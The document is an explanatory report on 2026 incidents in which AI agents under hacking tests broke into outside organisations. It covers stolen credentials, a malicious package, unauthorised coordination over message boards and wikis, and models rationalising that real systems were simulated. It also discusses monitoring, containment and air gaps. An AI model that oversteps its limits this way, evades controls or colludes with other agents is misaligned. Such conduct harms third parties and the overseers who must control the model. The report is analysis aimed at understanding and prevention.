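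The agents also used other organisations' systems. The Decoder reported in July that, according to OpenAI, they had compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI's technical report describes two cases at length: the Modal customer's application, and an account on an unnamed storage service where the agents kept stolen credentials and attack tools.

### Discovery and disclosure

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on Thursday 16 July and informed law enforcement. It could not yet say which model had powered the attack. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

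Meanwhile, the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 13 July they again took administrator control of the package server. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on accounts connected with the server. Over the next few hours agents read the 956 secrets and gained full control of a research cluster. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Some of these agents ran on another unreleased model, which had found the keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, so shutting down only the first model would not have prevented this.

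On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after a break-in. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned from this exchange that it was the attacker. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's package server while investigating the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

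The Decoder put the delay between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery at a week or more, but according to OpenAI's later reports, it was almost eight weeks, from the late-May sighting to 20 July. OpenAI released these details slowly. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information, and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI first described the earlier message boards publicly at Black Hat on 5 August.

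In an August blog post, OpenAI admitted that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". In a technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have". "Should have" fits the facts better, because staff had seen the agents' behaviour twice and an outage had forced them to look a third time.

OpenAI also says that the monitoring it now runs on models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI had such monitors before the incident but did not run them on these tests. But it improved the monitors with the incident in mind before testing them on the old records, and detecting a known attack is easier than detecting a new one. An alert would also have helped only if someone was willing to stop the run,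 and the staff who received one on 27 June were unwilling to do so. Under the new rules, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI has since tightened its network restrictions further, and it paused work on its most capable models in September after another failure.

### What outsiders traced afterwards

On 4 September, four researchers with no access to OpenAI's records, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, described another message board used by the company's agents, this time on public wikis. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, explains that the agents seemed to be working on a test of web research, with supposedly controlled web access. They discovered that they could edit wikis and exchanged thousands of messages about the test.

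OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits over three months on a small German site for programmers and resisted the moderator's attempts to remove them, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*. Repairing the package server could not have prevented this, because these agents already had web access and wrote on pages that were open to editing.

OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode only after Reuters reported it, according to Fortune (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks. If so, some of OpenAI's staff probably knew about it when the company published its detailed report on Hugging Face, nine days before the Reuters story. That report may be accurate about the July attack, but it did not cover everything OpenAI's agents had been doing to other people's websites.

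On 30 September Transluce, a research lab in San Francisco that monitors AI activity, reported that an AI agent had tried and failed to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, one of several targets. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) says that on 28 May and 9 June the agent sent 899 search queries about divorce records from 1905 to 1911, and that 13 of them contained "attack payloads", input designed to exploit a flaw in the site. The subject of the queries suggests that the agent was trying to answer a historical question and turned to hacking when ordinary searches failed, much as OpenAI's agents did when they could not open a file. Canada found no indication that its systems had been compromised, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

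Nobody has established whose agent it was. Transluce said in a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI agents targeted Canadian government website in failed hack attempt* that it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI", though the tactics matched other activity from about the same time, which it had traced to the company. The dates also fit, since OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet without permission by 26 May. But this evidence is only circumstantial. OpenAI could help settle the question by checking its logs for the 899 queries.

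## The incidents disclosed by Anthropic, Google and Meta

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests. By mid-September Anthropic, Meta and Google had all confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations during tests. All the incidents took place in test environments supplied by Irregular, a San Francisco company that checks unreleased models for security risks. The environments had a working internet connection that the developers had not expected, so the models could get out without defeating a sandbox.

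The tests were "capture the flag" exercises, much like the one that OpenAI's agents were taking.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic published the first disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 30 July. In each test, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were online because of what the company calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. Anthropic did not tell the models which systems were off limits. The models had their normal safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public versions.

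Anthropic considered the incident with Claude Opus 4.7 the most harmful. Irregular had made up a company for the model to attack, and a real company happened to have almost the same name. In four runs the model failed to get the flag from the simulated company, found the real company on the internet and attacked it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a much longer assessment published in early September, Anthropic added that in the most aggressive run the model also downloaded all the users' e-mail addresses, collected chat histories and deleted a user's account.

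Claude Mythos 5 tried to reach its fictional target by publishing a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the run trying to open a PyPI account, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. The package was online for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. In that time 15 real systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. Ordinary programmers would have had much less protection.

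The third model was a general-purpose research model that Anthropic had not released. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had finished the task. The model searched for the machine, scanned roughly 9,000 internet addresses and broke into one company's application, where it downloaded files and installed a script for remote control. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

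The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic disclosed it only in September. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the command from working. It tried to quit seven more times. It also broke into an outsider's machine, gained administrator access, changed settings and read one person's private information. A working stop command might well have prevented this. When Anthropic later replayed the research model's run with a way to quit without penalty, the model always quit within four turns of losing its target.

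Nobody noticed any of the four incidents at the time. Anthropic found three of them on 24 July, in a review of 141,006 test runs, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to reach had not detected anything.

Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident. Its first search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while gathering material for METR. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported the new case on 10 September. By then Anthropic had widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else of similar severity. This is reassuring, but Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts picked out by a first scan, so the result depends on how well one Claude model can recognise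 another's misconduct. The four incidents exclude an AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet, because the institute had deliberately given it access.

### Whether the models took real systems for part of the exercise

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so the models arguably had reasonable grounds to treat whatever they found as simulated.

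Anthropic largely withdrew this explanation in the September assessment, conceding that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Its researchers had since replayed three of the incidents from chosen points, changed the evidence shown to the model, and counted how often it carried on. The results varied considerably between models.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company. When the researchers interrupted the replays to ask, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the target. Stronger evidence that the business was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the real site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator cut the share to zero. This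 model's mistake was about permission, and clear limits in the original instructions might have prevented the attack.

Mythos 5's behavior is harder to excuse. Throughout its run, it wrote that the internet around it was simulated. Early on, it noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then dismissed the concern, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The researchers showed separate copies of the model the same outputs one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions.

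When the researchers made it more obvious that the internet was real, this changed what Mythos 5 wrote but did not clearly change what it did. It gave up its original route only when they inserted a line stating that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Measurements of its internal activity suggested that it had doubts it did not write down, but Anthropic considers the measurements inconclusive.

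The research model stopped on its own once it saw that the company whose systems it was in was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as one reason for "cautious optimism". But when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later, but nobody knows when. The company may have been lucky that the model stopped when it did in the original run.

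Anthropic now says its models show biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way lets them continue, and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The company found no sign that the models coordinated with others, hid what they had done or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The case for bias is fairly strong, since copies of the same model interpreted the same evidence very differently when they had no task to finish. There is a much weaker case that Mythos 5 was dishonest. Some of its answers contradicted each other, but Anthropic found no evidence that it knew its reasoning was misleading.

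In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that the environment was a simulation, which was true, so Anthropic is unsure how well the 30% figure predicts their behavior on real networks.

### What Anthropic changed

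Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its search found the first suspicious transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, describes the measures it then took. The company admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When the monitor finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and paused some training environments for several weeks.

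Outside testers who work with unreleased models that lack the usual cyber safeguards must now use a sandbox that, by default, has no internet access and connects only to the model. Before every evaluation, they must verify this isolation and check that the task has a solution, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it does not. They must also list the permitted targets and phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions. Tests that require the internet are still allowed if Anthropic and the tester can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its limits. For testing at least, these rules come close to the default that the scientists asked for six weeks later, and they include a criterion for exceptions, which the scientists' letter lacks.

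Clear instructions will not be enough on their own. Anthropic found that a reminder of the permitted targets stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. A rule at the top of the prompt may have little effect by the end of such a run, so monitoring matters more.

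Anthropic tested its monitors on the old transcripts, as OpenAI did. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But another set, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken insistence that everything was simulated. Anthropic has also given METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks.

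### Google's three companies

Google confirmed its incidents in statements to journalists and appears not to have published its own report. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the incidents took place in May, during a test that Irregular was running. The model's task was to retrieve information from software belonging to a fictional company inside the test environment. Here too the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and the model was not supposed to have internet access.

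Gemini broke into the systems of three companies, one by guessing passwords and the other two by using credentials left in a public repository. According to Sabin, it stopped as soon as it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026) wrote in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that it reportedly took no information from their systems. If both points are right, Gemini behaved better than Opus 4.7 did after a similar confusion of names. But Google has not released transcripts that would let anyone check, and Anthropic's first description of its own incidents turned out to be too favourable.

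Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Anthropic had informed Irregular on 27 July, so Google probably learned of the break-ins in the last days of July, at least eight weeks after they happened. The break-ins became public in September, when The Wall Street Journal reported them. Google confirmed the story on 18 September. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said her team had contacted the affected organisations and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Google therefore waited about seven weeks and spoke only after a newspaper had the story, whereas Anthropic published within a week of finding its first three cases.

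### How far the test's design was to blame

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the fullest account of the design. It concentrates on one exercise, in which a model had to help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular normally checks that an invented company name does not belong to a real business, but this time its staff missed a little-known website. The model received the target's name and internal addresses, but in "a handful of cases" models targeted the real website instead. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Anthropic's first count was six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500.

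The design was certainly at fault. An unused name or a blocked internet connection would have kept the real website out of the exercise. But nearly all the runs under the same conditions stayed inside the simulation, so the flaws made the attacks possible but not likely. The shared name also better explains how a model might attack one wrong company than how Gemini broke into three. It is not publicly known whether Google, like Anthropic, had told its model that there was no internet access.

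The internet connection may not have been a simple mistake. Irregular says that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. Sabin reports that a person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for evaluations that typically had internet access. This account fits Anthropic's word "misunderstanding" better than the "misconfiguration" that Meta blamed on Irregular. If this account is right, each side may have assumed that the other was handling containment.

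Irregular also says that the later disclosures all concern the issue Anthropic had already reported, and that this issue came from a single test scenario. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, which describes a different fictional scenario for each of its July incidents. All of them involved the open connection, but the confusion over a company's name explains only the Opus 4.7 case. Irregular further claims that the main incident shows nothing notable about any particular model. That is fair for hacking skill, because the website was poorly protected, but not for behaviour across Anthropic's incidents, where the models responded very differently to signs that they had left the exercise.

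### Meta's unnamed victim

Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August 2026, in a short statement to the press. According to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet" during a test. The model then exploited a security flaw in another organisation's service. ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the model as accessing the internet "on its own". This is accurate in that nobody told the model to go online, but by Meta's account the misconfiguration had already given it access.

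Meta gave no details of the model's instructions. An August letter to the company from a US senator (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026) describes the test as a capture-the-flag exercise, on the basis of press reports. Meta did not name the model either, as SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026) pointed out, although the senator's letter treats the name, Muse Spark 1.1, as part of Meta's disclosure. The name comes from unnamed sources in Mann's exclusive for the technology site The Information, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. One of them said that the model had also changed the victim's internal systems. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists the model's identity and the events inside the affected company as unconfirmed.

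The victim's name, the date of the break-in and the extent of the damage have not been disclosed. It is also unclear whether the victim had noticed anything, or when Meta found out. Irregular's notice to developers in late July suggests that Meta knew for about a week before it disclosed the break-in. Meta promised to publish a report when its investigation ended but does not seem to have done so.

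The victim may be a company that other developers' models had already attacked. Irregular told the Associated Press that Meta's case involved the same test-environment fault that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and later wrote that models from a few of its customers had targeted the same real website. During the Opus 4.7 attack, Anthropic found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com", which it suspects other AI agents had left behind. Models from competing laboratories may therefore have hacked one small company with weak security several times, so adding up the victims in the three developers' disclosures could overcount them.

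## Security lapse or misaligned behaviour: what the incidents have in common

The scientists gave two explanations for the summer's break-ins: poor security, and models whose behaviour their developers could not predict. The developers disclosed seven incidents.

| Developer and model | Was hacking part of the task? | Did the model knowingly leave its limits? | Weakness in the environment | Time until the developer knew | Harm |
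|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Yes, many agents noted it | Flaws in a shared package server with internet access | 9 days | Theft of credentials, private code and test data |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | It knew the target was real but usually thought it had permission | Open internet connection; real company with the fictional target's name | Up to 3 months | Theft of live data; one deleted user account |
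| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Yes | Unclear; it wrote that the internet was simulated | Open internet connection | Up to 3 months | Malicious package on 15 systems; entry to a security company's database |
| Anthropic, research model | Yes | Not at first; it stopped on recognising a real company | Open internet connection; target that shut down mid-task | Up to 3 months | Theft of files; script for remote control |
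| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Unclear; it tried eight times to quit | Open internet connection; broken quit command | About 7 months | Changed settings; exposure of one person's private information |
| Google, Gemini | Yes | Reportedly not; it stopped on recognising real companies | Open internet connection; shared company name | Probably 8 weeks or more | Entry to three companies; reportedly no theft of data |
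| Meta, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Reportedly yes | Unknown | Open internet connection | Unknown | Entry to one company; extent unknown |

Every model in the table was given a hacking task, so these cases reveal little about agents doing ordinary office work. Six of the seven cases also happened in Irregular's environments, through the same kind of open connection, so they are weaker evidence than six independent failures. OpenAI's training runs in May are better evidence about ordinary work, because agents misused the package server there even though nobody had asked them to attack anything.

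### The case for an ordinary engineering failure

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made this case most bluntly, twelve days before the letter appeared. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable", and said many AI laboratories lack a fundamental understanding of cybersecurity. Forlini notes that US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had also called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management".

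Security specialists have supplied details that LeCun did not. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to OpenAI's package server was "entirely unnecessary". Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who set out to referee the dispute, was as critical of OpenAI's security team as LeCun was. His *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) points out that when OpenAI rebuilt the server in July, it failed to fix an operating system flaw that had been public for weeks. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident.

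LeCun is almost certainly right that the six incidents in Irregular's environments were preventable, since blocking the connection would have stopped them. OpenAI's case is harder because its agents used some previously unknown flaws, which engineers couldn't have repaired in advance. OpenAI could still have cut the server's link to the internet. But ordinary precautions may not be enough for models this capable. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a tester who found that GPT 5.6-Cyber broke out of an off-the-shelf virtual machine often enough to "remove all doubt". The tester concluded that such machines have too many exploitable features to hold a cyber-capable agent.

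LeCun's claim that the agents did what they were asked is much weaker. OpenAI published the reasoning of one agent that wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that its instructions did not cover this, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. Other agents with the same kind of task refused to join the attack. If the attack had been part of the assignment, the agents would have had no reason to hesitate or refuse.

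LeCun returned to the subject in Seoul on 12 October, as 박 (2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with suitable safety standards AI development is safer than building jets. The first claim does not fit Anthropic's experience, because its models broke into real companies during the tests even though, according to Anthropic, they had their normal safety training. The comparison with jets depends on the standards, and the scientists' requests a day later included common containment standards.

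On both occasions, LeCun was mainly disputing the fear that AI will take over or wipe out humanity. Preventable break-ins are poor evidence for that fear, but they don't refute it, because a better sandbox would have stopped these agents without changing what they were inclined to do.

### The case for misaligned behaviour

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published a month before the letter, Yoshua Bengio traces that inclination to how developers train models. Models learn to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals, and after trial-and-error training they keep acting as if rewards were still coming. In effect, a model searches for the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and larger models trained for longer search better. Some of those actions, such as gaining access or cooperating with other agents, help with almost any goal, so a model can take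 them even if no one rewarded them directly.

Bengio presents these steps as hypotheses. If they are right, better sandboxes would only delay the problem, and such behaviour could keep getting more severe as models become more capable unless developers change how they train their most advanced models.

OpenAI's records support part of this account. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. OpenAI found that training had reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other more unauthorised messages as the run went on. The Stack cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had been warned that its training approach could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. Reuters, quoted by Platformer, reported that an agent had left notes on how to get around OpenAI's internal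 constraints, apparently for future versions of itself. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and could not establish a link to the July attack.

Other evidence fits Bengio's account less well. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. The investigators attributed this partly to a general inclination to help "peers", and OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised cooperation came from its training for teamwork. Both explanations still involve behaviour that the developer did not intend, but they are more complicated than a single-minded search for reward.

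After the incident, OpenAI also built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT. So the tendency to break in depended heavily on the setting, and measures much simpler than a new training method can suppress it. But even a hundredfold reduction may leave a few agents that break in among tens of thousands, and in July a message board started by one agent drew in hundreds of others.

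Khlaaf objects to the vocabulary of autonomy and intent. She thinks it lets OpenAI escape responsibility while advertising its models as extremely powerful. Bengio anticipated this objection, writing that words such as "seek" are shorthand for observable behaviour and that using them does not absolve companies, because the behaviour comes from the path those companies chose. His answer is convincing on responsibility. Choosing what to reward in training is an engineering decision, and a company can be as negligent about that as about a network connection.

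Bengio was less careful on 23 September, when he said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that AI agents from leading companies had acted "against instructions". That fairly describes OpenAI's agents, which got around controls meant to isolate them, but not Anthropic's models, which had no list of forbidden systems and had wrongly been told they were offline.

### Which explanation fits which incident

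The incidents can be sorted by whether clearer instructions would have prevented them. Such instructions would probably have prevented Opus 4.7's attack, since an explicit prohibition kept the model away from the real company in every replay. That attack fits the engineering explanation best. Google's case looks similar, but the evidence is second-hand. Mythos 5 is a better example of misalignment because it kept explaining away signs that the internet was real, and telling it plainly that the internet was real did not always stop it.

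The break-in at Hugging Face is the strongest case for misalignment, although OpenAI's security was also poor. The agents broke through a barrier rather than using an open connection, and many continued after noting that the attack was outside their task. Philip Torr, an AI safety expert at Oxford, told Scientific American that the incident shows "the problem of misspecified goals". Alan Woodward, a visiting professor, told the same magazine that the agent was not really "running amok". Both can be right, because a model can pursue the wrong goal without malice or rebellion.

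Anthropic's other two incidents have elements of both a security lapse and misaligned behaviour. The faulty quit command explains why the early version of Opus 4.6 could not end its run, but not why it broke into a stranger's machine. The research model might have stopped sooner if its target had stayed online. Meta has released too little information to classify its case.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* accepts both explanations and asks for work on both. It gives "misaligned goals" as an example of what might cause a security failure, which makes misalignment one source of such failures rather than a rival explanation. That view fits the incidents better than either explanation alone. LeCun could accept the letter's recommendation on sandboxes without changing his mind about anything he told Forlini.

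The choice between the two explanations matters more for agents that people use every day. Green, quoted by Willison (2026), warns that personal agents could pass on instructions through e-mail or shared documents, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server. A harmful instruction could then spread from agent to agent like a computer worm. Sandboxes offer limited protection because an agent that handles e-mail has to read messages from outside. It also needs to judge which instructions to trust.

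### Will such incidents continue and do more damage?

The scientists predict that without immediate changes such incidents will continue, and that later ones will be "far more damaging" to critical infrastructure. The first prediction is very likely right, at least for containment failures in general. Green reports that in September, weeks after announcing its repairs, OpenAI caught an agent using a chatbot outside its sandbox. This was much less serious than breaking into another company, but it showed that the repairs had not closed every route out of the sandbox.

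Few runs lead to a break-in, but developers carry out a great many runs. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, a developer that launched 50,000 similar runs would expect about two break-ins. That rate comes from environments left connected to the internet by mistake, so it should fall now that developers check their connections. But OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and the people who run them may not have OpenAI's monitoring or its reasons to be careful.

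Future incidents may do more damage because agents are gaining access as well as skill. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that better safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood of a failure, but that the damage a failure could do grows as models gain skill and access. Anthropic's staff now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have rejected out of hand a year earlier. The incentive to grant such access is strong because it makes developers more productive. The Center for AI Safety says that robust containment will probably take years to build, while models' abilities are advancing much faster. It expects many more escapes unless companies deliberately slow AI development.

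The known incidents only weakly support the word "far". None of the identified victims ran a power grid, a hospital or anything similar, and the models had no reason to cause an outage. Still, an action like Opus 4.7's deletion of a user's account could do serious harm on a hospital's network.

Developers have also changed their practices. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. It has also expanded training that rewards agents for stopping safely when a task is broken or impossible. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5 in simulation. These changes weaken the forecast, but they are recent, and most of the evidence that they work comes from the companies' own tests.

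The number of known incidents is a poor measure of the trend because it depends on how hard developers look. If more companies search their records, the count could rise even while the rate of break-ins falls, and a company that never looks would report none. The forecast also applies only if developers fail to make immediate changes. A year with few incidents would not refute it, because the signatories could credit changes that developers had made.

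## Air-gapping: how it works, what it costs and what it cannot stop

Air gaps are familiar in computer security. Factories and utilities traditionally kept the networks that control their machinery off the internet, and intelligence agencies separate their secret networks from public ones. Engineers know what it takes to run an air gap and how one tends to fail. But most of their experience is with outside attackers, while the danger with a cyber-capable model is that the model itself escapes.

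### How an air gap differs from a filtered connection

Two systems are air-gapped if they have no physical connection and data passes between them "only manually, under human control", according to the glossary of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2020). TechTarget's *air gap (air gapping)* adds that an air-gapped computer cannot connect wirelessly either.

*An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* uses "airgapping" more loosely than CISA does, to mean "disconnecting from the internet". A test machine that has no route to the internet but is wired to the company's internal network meets the letter's description but not CISA's. The difference matters because OpenAI's agents also took control of a research cluster inside the company, which cutting off the internet alone would not have protected.

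With a filtered connection, the cable stays in place and software or a special device controls what passes through it. An ordinary office firewall is a fairly weak filter. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) describes a much stronger type, which can link a secret network to a less trusted network. It blocks all data except what fits rules set in advance, and it combines several overlapping controls so that one failure does not defeat the filter. Defence and intelligence bodies have long used such links, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*.

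Even the strongest filter can let through something it should block. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against expecting one device between two networks to eliminate the risk. Its *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) is for organisations facing attackers who can find or buy previously unknown flaws and combine several in one attack. OpenAI's agents found and combined such flaws from the inside.

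A filter can also fail when an attacker finds a way to exploit an approved destination. Willison describes how researchers at Parameter Labs took over ChatGPT accounts through a preview feature that could load scripts from only a handful of websites. One of these was YouTube, and the researchers used a YouTube service to run their own code. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. An air gap avoids this kind of failure because it has no approved sites.

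Outsiders also struggle to judge a filter they have never seen. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a Harvard researcher understood why OpenAI might not want to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but argued that more of a design's problems would be found if more people looked at it. An air gap is so simple that a developer can describe it in full without helping an attacker much.

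### The parts of an air gap

An air gap first requires separate hardware, which for AI includes the chips that run the model. The model normally runs outside the sandbox. If its servers are online, an agent might exploit the link that carries messages between the model and the sandbox. A strict air gap therefore has to enclose the model and the wrapper as well as the sandbox.

That is awkward when an outside company does the testing, because the developer must either hand over a copy of the weights, its most valuable property, or keep a link to the model. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers allow a connection to the model and, by default, nothing else. By CISA's definition this is a filtered connection, though a very narrow one.

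Software for an air-gapped network has to be brought in from outside, and Mattermost's *What Is an Air-Gapped Network?* describes the usual procedure. Engineers assemble and verify the software on a separate, connected machine, then carry it across on approved storage media. They check and scan it again before installing it, in case someone tampered with the files on the way. Most organisations make such transfers infrequently, with a faster version of the same procedure for urgent security fixes.

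Some organisations replace some of the hand-carrying with a data diode, a device that lets data flow in one direction only. A diode pointing inwards could deliver software to a hacking test without giving the agents any way to send data out through it. Ordinary downloading does not work over a diode because the request for a file cannot get out, so engineers have to send in everything the agents might need. A diode also automates the transfer, so it too falls short of CISA's definition, although it removes the outward path, which matters most when the attacker is inside.

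The remaining part is controlling staff and the storage devices they carry. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025), a two-page guide from the US standards agency, sets out the routine this requires. An organisation should buy its own drives and treat all others as untrusted. Only named staff should use them, for stated purposes, and a log should record who used which drive and when. Staff should scan each drive before and after use, reformat it before moving it to different equipment, and block unneeded ports, with locks or epoxy resin if necessary. They should also compare checksums, short codes computed from a file's contents, to check whether the file has been altered.

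NIST wrote the guide for industrial plants, where staff need USB drives to update equipment and collect logs. WaterISAC's *New NIST Guide for OT Environments*, written for water utilities, says that eliminating these drives is not practical even behind an air gap. The same would be true of an AI laboratory that has to bring in software packages and take out results.

Some researchers want to build containment into the hardware as well. The Berkman Klein Center at Harvard describes Guillotine, a design by its director James Mickens with Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali. It adapts a hypervisor, the layer of software that runs virtual machines, to hold powerful AI models. It combines an air gap, hardware-enforced limits, and fail-safes like those in nuclear power plants. Guillotine is a proposal, so it offers no evidence yet of how well such a system would hold a real model.

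### One hacking test, run in two ways

If a developer tests how well a new model attacks software, using several hundred tasks like those in ExploitGym, nobody can fully predict which packages the agents will need.

In the first version, as in OpenAI's test, the only permitted connection out of the sandboxes is to a package server with internet access. This is convenient because nobody has to work out in advance which packages will be needed.

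Its weakness is that an agent that takes control of the server also gains its internet connection.

To run the same test behind an air gap, engineers first install each task on a connected machine that does not hold the model and record every package the installation requests. They download and verify those packages and the packages they depend on, then carry them to a package server with no outside connection. They load the model onto chips inside the gap. If an agent requests a missing package, it gets an error. When the test ends, staff take the scores and logs out and wipe the machines.

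| Event | One path to a connected package server | Air gap |
|---|---|---|
| An agent exploits an unknown flaw in the server | It can reach the internet | It controls a server with no way out |
| The fictional target shares a real company's name | An agent that gets out can attack the company | The agent cannot reach the company |
| An agent finds credentials in the test environment | It can try them on outside services | It can try them only inside |
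| Agents leave each other notes on the server | Possible | Still possible |
| A task needs a package that nobody foresaw | The server fetches it | The task waits until staff bring it in |

The air gap would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face and the break-ins from Irregular's test environments. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from cooperating, taking over the package server or spoiling the test by cheating. To prevent that, a developer has to give each agent its own server and its own copy of the packages.

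Most of the extra work is in supplying the packages. If one is missing, a capable model can fail, and the developer may conclude that the model is less dangerous than it is. The agent may also look for a way around the problem, as happened in July with unsolvable tasks. Engineers can find many of the missing packages beforehand by running the tasks with a weaker model, but they have to repeat the whole procedure whenever the tasks change.

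A developer who cannot afford all this could still get much of the protection just by cutting the package server's own link to the internet. The agents could then attack the internal network but not a stranger's website, unless the internal network offered another way out.

### Training, testing and deployment

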